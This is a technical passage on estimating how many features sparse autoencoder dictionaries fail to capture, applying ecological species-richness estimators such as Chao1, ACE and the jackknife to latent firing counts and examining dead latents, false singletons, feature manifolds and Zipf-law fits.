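Coverage is the share of individuals in the population that belong to species already seen. If every species is equally common, a sample with 80% coverage contains 80% of the species. For latents, n has to be the total number of firings, which is 6.4 million in the example. Coverage is then 99.9% and the estimate is 50,047, so only 47 latents would be missing. This number is small because the frequent latents account for nearly all firings and make the sample look almost complete.

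Chao and Shen-Ming Lee corrected for unequal frequencies in 1992 by adding a term that grows with their variation. The most common species can still dominate that term, so the abundance-based coverage estimator, ACE, applies the correction only to rare species, usually those seen at most ten times. Let S_rare be the number of these species, S_common the number of others and n_rare the number of sightings of rare species. The estimated total is

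S_common + S_rare/C + (f1/C) γ²

C is the coverage among rare species, 1 − f1/n_rare. The variation γ² is

γ² = (S_rare/C) × Σ i(i − 1) f_i / (n_rare (n_rare − 1)) − 1

with the sum running from i = 1 to 10, and it counts as zero if the result is negative. The method assumes that this one number adequately describes how much the rare species differ, including those that nobody has seen. A version for incidence data, ICE, works in a similar way.

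Corbet caught 385 species one to ten times each, for a total of 1,393 butterflies from those species. These counts give C = 0.915 and γ² = 0.44. The ACE estimate is 92 unseen species, almost the same as Chao's 94.

The agreement breaks down in smaller samples. In the example of fifteen answers from a language model, where Vipulanandan and colleagues assumed 21 unseen meanings, Chao's formula gives 2.25 and ACE gives 5.79. ACE is closer, but it relies heavily on one meaning that appeared eight times and contributes 56 of the 60 units in the sum for γ². Such a frequent meaning should carry almost no information about the missing ones. Had it appeared eleven times, ACE would have classed it as common, and the estimate would have dropped to 3.75.

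### The jackknife

The jackknife appeared earlier as a way to derive Good–Turing. Burnham and Overton (1979), in *Robust Estimation of Population Size When Capture Probabilities Vary Among Animals*, used it to estimate a total. Removing one draw loses f1/n species on average. If the number of unseen species shrinks in proportion to 1/n, multiplying this loss by n − 1 gives the number still missing, which is close to f1. Higher orders remove further terms, in 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. For large n, the estimates of the number unseen are:

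- first order: f1
- second order: 2f1 − f2
- third order: 3f1 − 3f2 + f3

For Corbet's data, these give 118, 162 and 176. For the dictionary, the first two orders give 6,000 and 8,500. The second-order estimate is nearer to the truth than Chao's, but it assumes for convenience that the number unseen follows a finite series in 1/n. With a fixed set of species, that number eventually falls exponentially as the sample grows, which no such series describes.

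The jackknife can also err in either direction. If all rare latents have the same λ, the first-order estimate is λ times the true number unseen, so it is three times the true number at λ = 3 and one tenth of it at λ = 0.1. Chao's bound would be right in both cases.

Burnham and Overton use a statistical test to choose the order of the jackknife, and Chao notes that researchers usually keep it below five. Li and colleagues in effect used a higher order for their theorem counts, without calling the method a jackknife. Their forecast with eight trials approached 8f1 − 28f2 + 56f3 − …, which is the eighth-order jackknife. This helps explain the inconsistent totals, because each higher order multiplies the counts, and their random errors, by larger numbers with alternating signs.

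### Using f3 and f4

Two more counts can raise Chao's floor without giving up its direction. Chiu and colleagues used Good–Turing in 2014 to estimate part of the bound's shortfall. In the form that Chao and Colwell give for incidence data, with n large, the improved bound adds

f3/(4 f4) × (f1 − f2 f3/(2 f4))

or nothing if the expression in brackets is negative. For Corbet, with f3 = 44 and f4 = 24, this adds 23 species and raises the floor from 94 to 117.

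The invented example does not specify f3 and f4. If they were 2,500 and 2,000, the improved bound would add about 1,190 latents, for a total of 56,334, still about 9,200 below the width. f3 and f4 count latents that fired three or four times, and most of the missing latents are much rarer than that.

Other combinations of the counts also give valid lower bounds. For example, f1 f2/(3 f3) gives 66 for Corbet's data. Puig and Kokonendji proved that within this family the original formula, which uses only f1 and f2, always gives the highest bound.

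| Method | Assumption needed for an accurate total | Unseen butterfly species | Unseen latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao | Rare species are equally frequent | 94 | 5,143 |
| Improved Chao | Rare species vary little in frequency | 117 | 6,334 if f3 = 2,500 and f4 = 2,000 |
| ACE | One number describes the variation among rare species | 92 | Requires f3 to f10 |
| Jackknife, first order | Number unseen shrinks as 1/n | 118 | 6,000 |
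| Jackknife, second order | Number unseen follows a series in 1/n and 1/n² | 162 | 8,500 |
| True number | | Unknown | 15,536 |

For a safety argument, Chao's two bounds are the most useful of these because they are known to err on the low side. This holds only if the singletons are genuine, since a false singleton raises f1 and can push the lower bound above the true total.

### Tests against known totals

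Wildlife researchers have tested these methods on populations of known size. In one experiment that Chao reanalysed, they penned 135 wild cottontail rabbits in a four-acre enclosure and set traps for 18 nights. They caught 76 different rabbits, 43 of them once and 16 twice. Two standard methods that assume all rabbits are equally easy to catch gave estimates of 96 and 97 rabbits. Chao's formula gave 134, with an interval of 103 to 202, and the third-order jackknife gave 159.

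A larger test shows that the match to within one rabbit was partly luck. A. D. Carothers ran a capture–recapture experiment on Edinburgh's 420 taxis, and Chao applied the estimators to fourteen subsets of the data, each with five sampling occasions. Most taxis in each subset appeared only once. Chao's estimates average 399 and the jackknife's average 285. The log-based intervals contain 420 in thirteen of the fourteen subsets, while the jackknife's intervals contain it in one.

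The individual estimates are much less impressive than their average. They range from 253 to 691, and five are above 420. The highest comes from a subset with 78 singletons and only five doubletons. One more doubleton would have lowered it from 691 to 591. The formula gives a lower bound when applied to expected counts, but when doubletons are few, the estimate from a single sample can be far above that bound. This is a minor worry with 3,500 doubletons. The only interval that misses the true value comes from the subset with the most doubletons, 48, where the estimate is 312 and the upper limit is 399.

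Rabbits and taxis are also easy cases, because their chances of being caught differ much less than the firing frequencies of latents. Tests on plants are closer to the problem. *Performance of nonparametric species richness estimators in a high diversity plant community* compares estimates from repeated samples with a complete field census, and finds that reasonable estimates required sampling at least 15–30% of the area. *Estimating species richness in hyper-diverse large tree communities* tests estimators on simulated tropical forests and five field datasets. It concludes that nonparametric estimators, the family that includes Chao's, are unsuitable for tropical forests because richness is high and samples are small. A large dictionary is more like a tropical forest than a rabbit population. A sample of ten million tokens would be a millionth of a ten-trillion-token corpus, although the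 share matters less than whether the rare latents have had a chance to fire a few times.

A researcher can often tell that an estimate is too low without knowing the true total. *Comparison of species richness estimators* plots Chao1 and ACE estimates for random subsamples of viral, microbial and immune-cell data. The estimates rose with sample size where the number of species found was still rising, and were consistent where that number had levelled off. The same plot is easy to make for a dictionary, using samples of 100,000, one million and ten million tokens. If the estimate is still rising at ten million, it has not yet reached the total.

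## What a trained dictionary does to the counts

A dictionary cannot record a feature for which it has no latent, whereas a butterfly net can catch a species that nobody has named. When such a feature is active on a token, its contribution to the activations either ends up in the reconstruction error or changes how strongly other latents fire.

Suppose a researcher deletes half the invented dictionary's latents at random and counts again on the same 100,000 tokens. S falls to about 25,000, f1 to 3,000 and f2 to 1,750. Chao's lower bound on the total becomes 27,571, half the earlier 55,143, and nothing in the counts shows that 32,768 latents were deleted.

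More text does not help, because as the sample grows, every live latent eventually fires many times, f1 falls to zero, and the estimated total settles on the number of live latents. The three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would therefore give three different totals for the same model. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in the widest dictionary are alive. In some newer dictionaries, the live count is almost the same as the width. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.025% of latents stayed silent over 10 million tokens, which would be at most 16 latents in a dictionary of 65,536.

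Other evidence shows that dictionaries miss something. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. But this loss can't be converted into a number of missing features, and some of the error may come from noise or from structure that isn't made of features.

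### A test with a known answer

A dictionary's known number of latents is still useful for testing the estimators. The researcher runs the model on a large reference corpus, say a billion tokens, and counts the latents that fire at least once (the live count). The researcher then draws 100,000 tokens from the corpus, ideally from different documents, and applies the estimators to this sample. Several hundred such samples would show how far each estimate typically is from the live count, and how often a 95% interval contains it.

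The reference corpus must be much larger than the sample. Latents are usually considered dead if they don't fire over 10 million tokens, but a latent that fires on average once per 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in that test. It would fire about 100 times in a billion tokens.

An estimator that fails this test is unlikely to do better on the model's features. Passing is weaker evidence, because the result applies to features only if their frequencies are distributed like those of the latents. Training makes that similarity doubtful at the low-frequency end of the distribution, where it matters most.

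### Features too rare to learn

A dictionary needs examples of a feature to learn a latent for it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model. A feature that occurs on one token in a million would appear in about 8,000 of these vectors, but one that occurs on one token in a billion would appear in only about eight. The researchers suggest that this makes rarer features harder to discover. Their wider dictionaries kept finding more features, and rarer ones, so they concluded that they had not found all the features of even this small model.

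The training algorithm adds to the problem. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) analyses Adam, the optimizer used to train many dictionaries, for K features whose frequencies fall as a power of their rank, with exponent a. Under simplifying assumptions, the fastest-learned directions converge at least K^(a/2) times as fast as the slowest. With 16,384 features and a = 1, they converge at least 128 times as fast.

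Wider dictionaries also get less training data per latent. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training grows roughly as the width to the power 0.65. A dictionary 100 times wider therefore needs about 20 times as many tokens, or a fifth as many per latent. They note that this trend must eventually break, because otherwise the training signal for each latent would shrink towards zero.

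Rare features that reach the dictionary often share a latent. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that the most common tokens get their own latents, while less common tokens with similar meanings share one. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where 28% of latents that respond to a single token correspond to tokens outside the 10,000 most frequent, compared with 53% of latents that respond to several things.

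When features share latents, Chao's formula can miss almost all of the unseen features. For example, if 10,000 rare features each have 0.2 expected firings in the sample, about 8,187 of them stay silent. If each feature had its own latent, Chao's formula would recover this number because the frequencies are equal. If every ten features share a latent instead, there are 1,000 latents with two expected firings each. Chao's formula correctly estimates that about 135 of these latents stay silent, but this is about 60 times lower than the number of unseen features.

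### Dead latents and how training revives them

Methods for preventing dead latents affect which latents a researcher can count. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without these methods. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by starting each latent's encoder and decoder in the same direction and by training dead latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error.

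Bricken and colleagues used resampling instead. At four points in training, they looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They pointed each of these towards an input that the dictionary reconstructed badly, and gave it small encoder weights so that it would fire only weakly at first. With 8,192 activation vectors per step, 12,500 steps cover about 102 million vectors. A latent that had correctly learned a feature occurring once in 100 million tokens would have a 36% chance, at each check, of not having fired in that window and so losing what it had learned. Resampling therefore removes latents from the rarest part of the distribution.

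The number of live latents also depends on the geometry of the activations. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained dictionaries with identical settings on different models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The cause was a large constant offset in the activations. A latent whose starting direction points away from the average activation gets a negative input on every token, so it never fires and never receives a training signal.

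They measure the offset as the length of the average activation divided by the typical size of the variation around it. For a test on 100,000 inputs, the expected share of latents that start out permanently negative is

Φ(−4.26 / offset)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is about one in 100,000 for an offset of 1 and 39% for an offset of 15, roughly AlphaFold3's value. TopK dictionaries fare worse, because a latent with a positive input must also outrank its competitors. Subtracting the average activation before training cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On ESM3, another protein model, a dictionary trained in this way recovered more biological concepts than an ordinary one four times as wide.

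Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries without dead latents on every language model they tried, so the problem of dead latents is worst elsewhere. Training settings still matter when the offset is moderate. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) reports an experiment with a high learning rate in which 40.7% of a sparse autoencoder's latents died, but only 0.5% died when the average was subtracted. The number of live latents can therefore change by a large factor while the model and its features stay the same.

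### The ultra-rare cluster

Some latents fire but aren't useful. When Bricken and colleagues plotted firing frequencies on a logarithmic scale, the plots for many of their dictionaries had two peaks. In one case, the peaks were near one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. They could interpret almost all the latents around the higher-frequency peak but almost none around the lower-frequency one, which they called the ultralow density cluster. They thought this cluster was an artifact of training the dictionary, not a property of the language model.

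In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda repeated part of Anthropic's study. About 60% of the latents in his dictionary fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, compared with 7% in the original study's main dictionary. These rare latents had almost the same encoder direction as one another, and on one input 95% of them fired together. The direction was also the same across random seeds, which Nanda took as a sign that it reflected something real in the model.

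Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) explains these latents in a way that supports the artifact view. They apparently never learned a direction that helped with reconstruction. Whenever one fired, it only added to the error and the penalty, so training pushed it to fire less. One way to suppress firing was to put negative weight on neurons that are weakly active on all text and so act as a nearly constant input. These neurons were the same for every latent, so the encoder directions became similar. A latent's encoder changes only when the latent fires, so the latent dies more slowly as it fires less often. This fits Bricken and colleagues' observation that longer training kills more of these latents.

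Training has improved since then. In April 2024, Anthropic's team reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, without resampling. There could still be an ultra-rare cluster, because latents that fire occasionally count as alive. Only a histogram of firing frequencies would show it.

Such a cluster can dominate the estimates. Suppose 10,000 latents each fire independently on one token in 10 million. In a sample of 10 million tokens, they produce about 3,679 singletons and 1,839 doubletons. Latents at the higher peak each fire about 100 times and produce almost none. Chao's formula then gives a correct estimate of about 3,679 unseen latents, but all of them are leftovers from training.

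If latents fire together, as Nanda observed, the estimate can exceed the dictionary's width. Suppose the invented dictionary was trained with a penalty on activity, and 10,000 of its silent latents tend to fire together. One unusual token that activates 9,500 of them raises f1 from 6,000 to 15,500 and S from 50,000 to 59,500. Chao's total then rises from 55,143 to 93,821, although the dictionary has only 65,536 latents. A TopK dictionary avoids such extremes because at most K latents can fire on each token.

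One remedy is to remove the cluster before counting. In small dictionaries, a frequency cut-off was often enough to separate it, but in wide ones with a strong penalty, its frequencies overlapped with those of the other latents. Bricken and colleagues could still separate the two groups using each latent's bias and the agreement between its encoder and decoder directions. A frequency cut-off alone would also discard genuine rare latents, and with them most of the evidence about unseen ones.

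### False singletons

A latent can fire when the feature it usually represents is absent. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their text. When the latent was strongly active, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. Counting only firings above some threshold would remove many doubtful firings and some real ones, so f1 and f2 depend on the threshold the researcher chooses.

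*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) measured such errors on artificial activations with known features. It scored each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature using F1, which combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best type of dictionary averaged about 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Allowing more latents to fire per token caught more true occurrences but added false firings. Gao and colleagues found evidence that TopK dictionaries produce fewer spurious firings than those trained with a penalty.

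False firings distort the counts of rare features most. If a feature occurs on one token in 10 million and its latent fires by mistake on one in a million, ten of every eleven firings are false. The latent would probably not fire at all in a sample of 100,000 tokens, but if it did, it would most likely be a false singleton.

The table shows how Chao's estimate for the invented dictionary changes if some of its 6,000 singletons are false and all its doubletons are genuine.

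| False singletons | Genuine singletons | Estimated unseen latents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 5,143 | 55,143 |
| 600 | 5,400 | 4,166 | 53,566 |
| 1,500 | 4,500 | 2,893 | 51,393 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,286 | 48,286 |

Because the formula squares f1, halving the singletons divides the estimate of unseen latents by four. In the sample of 6.4 million firings, 600 false singletons correspond to only one mistaken firing in about 10,700, yet they change the estimate by 977, more than five times its standard error of 174.

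### A correction from microbial ecology

Microbial ecologists face the same difficulty when they identify species by DNA, since a misread sequence can look like a new species seen once. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, discard the observed f1 and predict it from the next three counts, on the assumption that those are reliable. They apply the Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind Chao's bound one step higher, which gives f1 ≥ 2f2²/(3f3), and then use Good–Turing to estimate the shortfall. For a large sample, the predicted number of singletons is

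2f2²/(3f3) + 2f2 × (f2/(3f3) − f3/(4f4))

One of their examples is a set of virus sequences from pig faeces, with 8,025 types seen once (singletons), 605 seen twice, 129 seen three times and 41 seen four times. Replacing the observed singleton count with the formula's prediction of 2,831 lowers Chao's estimate of the total from 62,057 types to 10,261. Two other published methods gave totals of 1,990 and 846,113 for the same sample, so the estimate depended mostly on how singletons were treated.

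The correction is still used, but it can fail when counts are small. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data*, a 2025 study of insects, had to adapt it because sparse data sometimes produced negative results. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* warns that DADA2, a popular program for cleaning sequence data, goes further and removes singletons, while Deblur, another such program, keeps them. Without singletons, Chao's formula always gives zero as the number missing.

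The correction has a serious weakness for latents because it cannot distinguish false singletons from a large number of genuinely rare latents. With the earlier assumptions of f3 = 2,500 and f4 = 2,000, it predicts 4,346 singletons for the invented dictionary and lowers the estimated total from 55,143 to 51,044. If all 6,000 singletons were genuine, the lower estimate would be further from the true width. Chiu and Chao also found that their formula predicts too few singletons when samples are small and species differ greatly in abundance.

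The error can be large if frequencies follow a power law. When frequency is proportional to the inverse square of rank, the expected values of f1, f2, f3 and f4 are in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1 to 0.625. The formula predicts f1 from the other three as 3.7 instead of 8, so it would reject more than half of the singletons even if none were false.

Chiu and Chao also suggest plotting f1 against sample size. In their simulations of 2,000 species, the number of true singletons eventually declined, but the observed count kept rising when 10% of individuals were misread as new species. This check works less well for a dictionary. Mistaken firings fall on a fixed set of latents, so f1 must eventually decline even with errors. A long tail of rare latents can also keep f1 rising for a long time when there are no errors.

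Interpretability researchers can at least inspect the singletons directly. If 20 of a random sample of 200 fired on text unrelated to their usual meaning, about 10% of the 6,000 would be false, give or take 4 percentage points. The researchers would need more examples from a larger corpus to learn each singleton's usual meaning.

### How training divides latents among features

Even with accurate counts, latents may not match features one-to-one, because a dictionary may split one feature among several latents, or a specific latent may fire in place of a general one on some inputs. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* estimates that about 65% of the latents in a larger dictionary repeat or split those of a smaller one, and 35% capture something new.

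Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model how many features a dictionary of width N would find. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features do not interfere, while acknowledging that real dictionaries violate both assumptions. If feature i has frequency p_i and receives n_i latents, training then amounts to choosing the n_i that minimize

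Σ p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ n_i = N

where L_i is the loss on feature i when it is present.

A feature that is simply present or absent needs only one latent, so the best dictionary with N latents gives one to each of the N most frequent features. Doubling N doubles the number of features found, and every missing feature is rarer than those found.

Some features have several dimensions, such as an angle that can take any value around a circle. Michaud and colleagues call these feature manifolds. In their experiments, a dictionary could keep lowering its loss by covering a circle with dozens of latents, each responding to a short arc. If the circular feature occurs often enough, adding another latent for it can reduce the total loss more than adding the first latent for a rare feature.

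To see when this matters, let p_i fall as i^(−(1+α′)) and let the loss on every feature fall as n_i^(−β). At the optimum, one more latent brings the same gain wherever it goes, which makes n_i proportional to

i^(−(1+α′)/(1+β))

If β is larger than α′, this falls more slowly than 1/i. Common features then take a shrinking share of the latents as the dictionary grows, and the number of features found is proportional to N. If β is smaller than α′, the sum over all features converges, so the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents at any width. The last feature to get a latent is the one for which n_i is about 1, and the number of features found grows only as

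N^((1+β)/(1+α′))

With α′ = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features.

A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation with α′ = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues let only the most frequent feature benefit from extra latents and made every other feature either present or absent. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents went to the first one.

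Latents of this kind would also distort the frequency counts. Suppose a feature occurs on 1% of tokens and is covered by 10,000 latents, one of which fires each time the feature occurs. Each latent fires on one token in a million, so a sample of 100,000 tokens contains about 905 singletons and 45 doubletons from this feature. Chao's formula then gives an estimate of about 9,000 unseen latents, all of which represent the feature already seen.

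Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave like this, since nobody knows α′ or β for a real model. Their strongest evidence against it comes from artificial manifolds whose points vary in strength as well as position, as features in real models seem to do. On these, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. Dictionaries could use 10,000 latents or more only on hollow spheres, where every point has the same strength. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05.

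They also looked for signs of crowding in real dictionaries, since latents that cover the same manifold should have very similar decoder directions. In dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a near-duplicate. In one with about 262,000 latents, they examined the few that had an almost identical nearest neighbour, and that neighbour was always dead. Near-duplicates were more common in a dictionary for the image model Inception-v1, but these could be copies of one another rather than latents covering a manifold, since the dictionary's training penalty does little to discourage copies.

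The firing frequencies of latents are an uncertain guide to α′ because feature splitting and the covering of manifolds change them. Michaud and colleagues speculatively estimate α′ from the rates at which language models improve with size, which suggest values between 0.07 and 0.34. If β were 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide would find 9.6 times as many features at α′ = 0.07 and 6.1 times as many at α′ = 0.34.

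## Do firing frequencies follow Zipf's law?

How many rare features a model might have depends on how quickly firing frequencies fall from the most common latents to the rarest. Many researchers assume that they follow Zipf's law. The linguist George Zipf observed that the second most common word in a text appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. In its general form, the law gives the i-th most frequent latent a frequency of

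p_i = C / i^a

where C is a constant and a is the rank exponent, which is close to 1 for words. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes (a log–log plot), this is a straight line with a slope of −a. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the law by default for their artificial data, and Michaud and colleagues built their model of dictionary width on it.

### Three exponents for one law

The law can also describe how many latents have each frequency. Solving the formula for i shows that (C/p)^(1/a) latents have a frequency of at least p, so the density of latents at frequency p is proportional to p^(−(1 + 1/a)).

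A third form describes how the seen count grows. In a sample of n tokens, latents with frequencies well above 1/n will probably fire, and those with frequencies well below 1/n probably won't. The seen count is therefore roughly (Cn)^(1/a), which is Heaps' law. Its exponent, 1/a, is the tail index. Heaps' law requires a to be greater than 1, and if a is smaller, the seen count grows almost in proportion to the amount of text until the latents run out.

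| Rank exponent a | Exponent of the frequency distribution, 1 + 1/a | Exponent of Heaps' law, 1/a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 2.75 | Does not apply |
| 0.74 | 2.35 | Does not apply |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 (limiting case) |
| 1.20 | 1.83 | 0.83 |
| 1.43 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Papers use α for different columns of this table. In *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2019), α is the rank exponent. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), it is the exponent of the frequency distribution. Michaud and colleagues use it for the rank exponent minus 1.

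Even words don't follow Zipf's law with a single exponent. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites a finding that in many languages the exponent of the frequency distribution is about 1.7 for rare words and about 2 for words more frequent than one in 10,000. A smaller exponent in the frequency distribution corresponds to a larger rank exponent, so the rank exponents are about 1.43 for the rare words and 1 for the common ones, and the rank plot becomes steeper towards the rare end.

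The conversions also break down at low counts, where chance has a large effect. Corral and colleagues quote an exact result by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot for a random sample from an endless list that follows Zipf's law. The share of seen types that appear exactly k times is

(1/a) × Γ(k − 1/a) / (Γ(1 − 1/a) × k!)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. It follows that singletons make up a share 1/a of the types seen, and that f2/f1 equals (1 − 1/a)/2, which is always less than one half. In the invented dictionary, f2/f1 is 0.58, so its frequencies can't follow an endless power law.

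### Why a straight line is weak evidence

The most common way to fit the law is to take logarithms of the ranks and frequencies, fit a straight line by least squares, and report its slope and R², the share of the variation that the line explains. Clauset and colleagues tested line fitting on 10,000 artificial values with a true distribution exponent of 2.5. A line through the histogram gave an estimate of 1.5, with a stated error of 0.1. A line through the rank plot gave a closer estimate, 2.57, but its stated error was 0.006, so the true value was more than ten standard errors away.

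They also plotted samples of 100 values from a power law, an exponential and a lognormal (a distribution in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve). All three looked roughly straight on a log–log plot. A power law must look straight, but so do many other distributions.

Rank plots make the problem worse. Sorting guarantees that the points never rise from left to right, so a falling line fits almost any distribution fairly well. For lognormal frequencies in any large dictionary, the calculated R² is about 0.82, whatever the median frequency or the spread. Fitting only ranks 100 to 20,000 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents raises R² to about 0.96, although the curve is still not a power law.

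Least squares also weights every latent equally. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the rarer half occupies only the last 7% of the logarithmic rank axis, so the rare latents strongly influence the slope.

### Fitting by likelihood

Clauset and colleagues recommend maximum likelihood, which chooses the exponent that makes the observed counts most probable. Let x_j be the number of times that latent j fired, and use only the m latents that fired at least x_min times. The exponent of the frequency distribution is then approximately

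1 + m / Σ ln(x_j / (x_min − ½))

and its standard error is this value minus 1, divided by √m. The approximation is accurate to about 1% if x_min is at least 6.

To choose x_min, they try different values and keep the one that minimizes the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted law. They then test whether this gap is larger than chance would produce by generating about 2,500 artificial datasets from the fitted law and fitting each one again. They reject the power law if 10% or fewer of these datasets have a larger gap than the real data.

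A power law that passes this test may still not be the best description of the data. The last step compares the probability of the data under the power law with their probability under alternatives, such as the lognormal and a power law with an exponential cut-off. Of 24 datasets that researchers had thought might follow power laws, 17 passed the earlier test, but the comparison ruled out the lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of files sent over the web. Clauset and colleagues doubt that any test could distinguish a power law from a lognormal without an extremely large dataset. They also warn that two curves can agree wherever there are data and still differ greatly when extrapolated.

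They consider the words in *Moby Dick* the only truly convincing power law of the 24. Even there, the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive (p = 0.69). The fit also excludes most of the vocabulary, because x_min was 7 and only 2,958 of the novel's 18,855 distinct words occur at least that often. The exponent of 1.95, equivalent to a rank exponent of 1.05, therefore describes only the most frequent 16% of the distinct words.

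This is a serious limitation for counting unseen features. In the literature on power laws, the "tail" means the largest values, which for latents are the highest firing frequencies. The exponential cut-off is also at that end. A likelihood fit can therefore describe the common latents well while discarding the singletons and doubletons. To test the fit at the rare end, a researcher would have to assume a distribution of firing frequencies, calculate the f1, f2, f3 and so on that it predicts, and compare these with the observed counts.

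### What the measured curves look like

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a "dictionary power law hypothesis" and tested it on three TopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The dictionaries had 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents, with K set to 64, 128 and 256, so the average latent in each fired on one token in 256. They counted firings on 100,000 held-out tokens and fitted straight lines to log frequency against log rank. The rank exponents were between 1.00 and 1.20, slightly lower for larger dictionaries, and R² was between 0.868 and 0.887. The law fitted the middle of each curve, but the rarest latents fired much less often than it predicted.

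They call this strong evidence for a power law, which seems overstated. A lognormal, which bends downward along its whole length, would give an R² of 0.82, only slightly lower than their values.

Michaud and colleagues measured lower slopes in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope was 0.74 for a dictionary with about 16,000 latents and 0.57 for one with about 32,000.

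*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) reports the best fit, using public dictionaries trained by Gao and colleagues. R² was 0.982 for the whole curve and 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, the latents again fired less often than predicted. Ayonrinde fitted a shifted version of the law, 1/(i + b)^a, where i is the latent's rank. The shift b flattens the curve for the most frequent latents. Ayonrinde found a of about 1.0 and b of about 6.8 for GPT-2 Small, and gives a = 1 and b = 2.7 for written English.

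Gao and colleagues found instead that the frequencies in their own dictionaries were roughly lognormal. A histogram of the logarithms was approximately a bell curve. The two descriptions give similar curves over the middle ranks but differ for rare features, where a lognormal falls ever more steeply.

*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained TopK dictionaries on retrieval models, which search engines use to match queries with documents. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents, 16 of them active on each token, and the latents were used as search terms in place of words. The paper plotted the latents' frequencies for one of the models over MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, and judged them to be Zipfian but "not a perfect fit". Many latents at the top of the curve were active almost everywhere, and the rest of the curve was less steep than the one for words. The fit was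 good enough for search, because the search formula only needs some terms to be much rarer than others, but it doesn't help determine an exponent.

The most frequent latents can't follow the simple law. With a = 1, 16,384 latents and 64 active per token, C would be 6.2, so the six most frequent latents would have to fire on more than 100% of tokens. In dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the most frequent latent fired on about 40% of tokens and became more active later in the text. Others responded to early positions (35%), the first token (30%) and repetitive text (20%). *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls latents "dense" if they fire on more than 10% of tokens. These latents have little bearing on how many features are missing, but they account for part of L0 and can distort a line fitted to the whole curve.

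Exact counts at the rare end are more useful, and *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) reports some for a transformer trained on health records. Of 8,192 latents, 480 never fired and 545 fired between one and nine times. The latter are 7% of the latents that fired at all, whereas Mandelbrot's formula predicts 81% for an endless list with a = 2. The power law therefore does not continue at the rare end, which is expected in a dictionary with a fixed number of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes a smooth, long-tailed distribution for 4,096 latents in a speech model, none of which went a million tokens without firing.

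### One bent curve instead of several exponents

The slopes range from 0.57 to 1.20, but much of this apparent disagreement could come from differences in the ranks that each fit covers. A lognormal curve is shallow among the most frequent latents and steep among the least frequent, so the measured slope depends on the ranks fitted. Ranks 100 to 10,000 include 60% of a dictionary with 16,384 latents but only 30% of one twice as wide. The slope over those ranks should therefore be lower in the wider dictionary, even if the distribution of frequencies has the same shape.

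The table shows the slopes that lognormal frequencies would give if their spread were chosen to match the first measurement. About two thirds of the latents would then have frequencies within a factor of about three of the median. The ranges cover slopes measured from the end points and by least squares. The last row assumes that Peter and Søgaard gave all latents equal weight.

| Dictionary | Ranks | Measured slope | Slope from lognormal frequencies |
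|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 16,384 latents (Michaud and colleagues) | 100 to 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.74 (matched) |
| Gemma Scope, 32,768 latents (Michaud and colleagues) | 100 to 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.58 to 0.59 |
| Three TopK dictionaries (Peter and Søgaard) | All | 1.00 to 1.20 | 0.98 to 1.10 |

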